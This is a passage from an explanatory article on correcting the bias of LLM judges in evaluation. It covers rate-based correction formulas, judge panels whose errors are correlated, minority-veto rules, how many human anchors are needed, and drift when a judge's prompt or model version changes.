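Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the true share and the judge's two rates together, and keeps the rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the simpler methods they tested, and up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative when they also let the rates vary with the judge's confidence.

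### When the rates change with the work

The formula assumes that the judge's two rates are the same on the anchors and on the work it grades. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still holds when the share of valid work differs between the two. But if broken apps from beginners crash at once while those from experienced teams fail in subtle ways, the judge will catch more of the beginners' broken apps, and a rate measured on one group will be wrong for the other.

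*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how badly this can go. Mistral Large judged the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. The denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, mainly because the judge was poor at rejecting Gemma's wrong answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
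|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared pair of rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the problem did not show in its interval. Measuring the rates separately removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use.

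The paper recommends comparing the denominators for the different sources before applying the same correction to all of them. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two denominators were close enough that the difference could have been chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

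Another method avoids the small denominator. It starts from the valid share in a sample that humans have labelled and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (accepted share overall − accepted share in the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, this method gave Gemma a lead of 14.9 points, which is too large but in the right direction. The labelled sample must resemble the whole batch, and Lee and colleagues found that the estimate becomes biased when the sample has a different share of valid work. The method would therefore suit a random sample of this year's entries. Anchors left over from last year need the two-rate formula instead, along with some evidence that the rates haven't changed.

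### Fourteen judges at once

Jain and colleagues applied the same accepted-share equation to all 14 judges and all 14 sources of comments in the Singapore study. This gives 196 accepted shares from which to estimate 42 unknowns, which are a valid share for each source and two rates for each judge. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the shares, and the human-labelled sources help keep the judges' leniency from skewing the estimates.

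Without any labelled source, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. When the fit included five of the six labelled sources, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Labelling takes a lot of work, about 200 person-hours for the five sources that the researchers labelled themselves.

The regression's 1.2-point error looks less impressive given how similar the sources were. Their shares of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%, and four of the six were between 92.8% and 93.5%. Guessing that each source matches the average of the other five, without using a judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression did better, but the study doesn't show how it would perform on a source with only 40% valid comments. The regression also relies on fixed rates, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

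They also tested a simpler rule, the minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. Its largest error was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. They needed human labels to find that 4 was the best threshold.

The veto still rejected only 30.9% of the invalid comments. It also rejected 4.5% of the valid ones, and its estimates were good because these two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. At those rates, the errors balance when about 94% of the comments are valid. If only 40% were valid, the veto would accept 80% of the comments. A stricter veto would also be limited, because all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. Even a rule that let any single judge reject a comment would accept those.

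### Why panels of judges share errors

Averaging several judges works when their errors are independent, since one judge's generous mistake then tends to cancel another's harsh one. If k judges have errors of the same size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

one judge's error × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

Three judges with independent errors would cut the error by 42%. When the correlation between their errors is 0.75, three judges cut it by 9%, and an unlimited number would cut it by only 13%.

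The UK models were close to the second case. After accounting for the human mark, Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Mistakes in the human marks may explain part of this. But at each university, the best combination of the three models was not significantly more accurate than the best single model.

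Pooling the models' scores was still useful, because the best model differed between universities and the average performance was close to the best model's at each. Agreement between the models was not a sign of accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks worst.

Judges of different designs can make the same mistakes. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, the classifier that writes no text, with three language models on nine sets of human-rated work. For 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors on the seven sets with graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. In most of these cases the human raters had disagreed among themselves, so some of the "errors" may be defensible.

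The median verdict of the four judges did not significantly beat the most accurate judge on any of the nine sets. The researchers also simulated a two-step system in which Jev judges everything and passes its least certain verdicts to a language model. This gained at most 2 percentage points over the best single judge, even with a cut-off chosen in hindsight. The system was much better at saving money, matching the best language model on seven of the nine sets for less than half the cost.

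Averaging a panel's scores doesn't remove differences in leniency either. On the Brazilian essays, averaging the judge that was 30 points too generous with the one that was 189 points too harsh gives scores about 80 points too low. The organisers would still need anchors to detect that error.

### How many anchors, and how long they last

For an offset, a few dozen anchors are often enough. A rough rule for the number is

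n = (2 × SD of the errors ÷ acceptable error in the offset)²

In the ten-project audit, the judge's errors had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, so estimating its leniency to within half a point takes about 29 projects ((2 × 1.35 ÷ 0.5)²). In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the error after subtracting an offset was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10.

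Kucia and colleagues asked how many essays it takes to show that a judge is lenient or harsh. The median was 5 to 10, depending on the collection of essays, but in two of the three collections one case in ten needed about 176 or more. The largest number was 1,460, for a judge only 0.05 points too harsh on a six-point scale, which hardly needs correcting. The small numbers are somewhat too low, because the researchers added essays five at a time and stopped as soon as the result looked significant, which makes early false alarms more likely.

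Correcting an accepted share takes many more labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with rates of 90% and 70%, about 200 labelled items give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30% of the items, so the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge accepted 50%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

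For the judge with rates of 96% and 25%, the same formula gives a requirement of about 4,000 labels to estimate the true share in the 40% pool to within 5 points. That is the requirement even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and about three-quarters of the labels on invalid items. Labelling a random sample directly would take about 370 labels, and a hackathon with 200 projects could check them all.

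Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can beat using the same human labels on a random sample. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

A correction stops being valid when the judge changes, even if only the prompt is different. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric instead of only the scale, its scores on one collection of essays went from an average of 0.39 points too harsh to 0.05. Keeping the old offset would then make the scores about a third of a point too generous.

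A new model version has the same effect, but the organisers can reuse the panel's scores. They can run the new version on the old anchors and calculate a new offset. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that using 100 essays to set a separate offset for each version removed, on average, the false 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of cases.

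The anchors go out of date when the work or the standard changes. If next year's hackathon attracts hardware projects, or the organisers define "impact", the panel will have to score new anchors.
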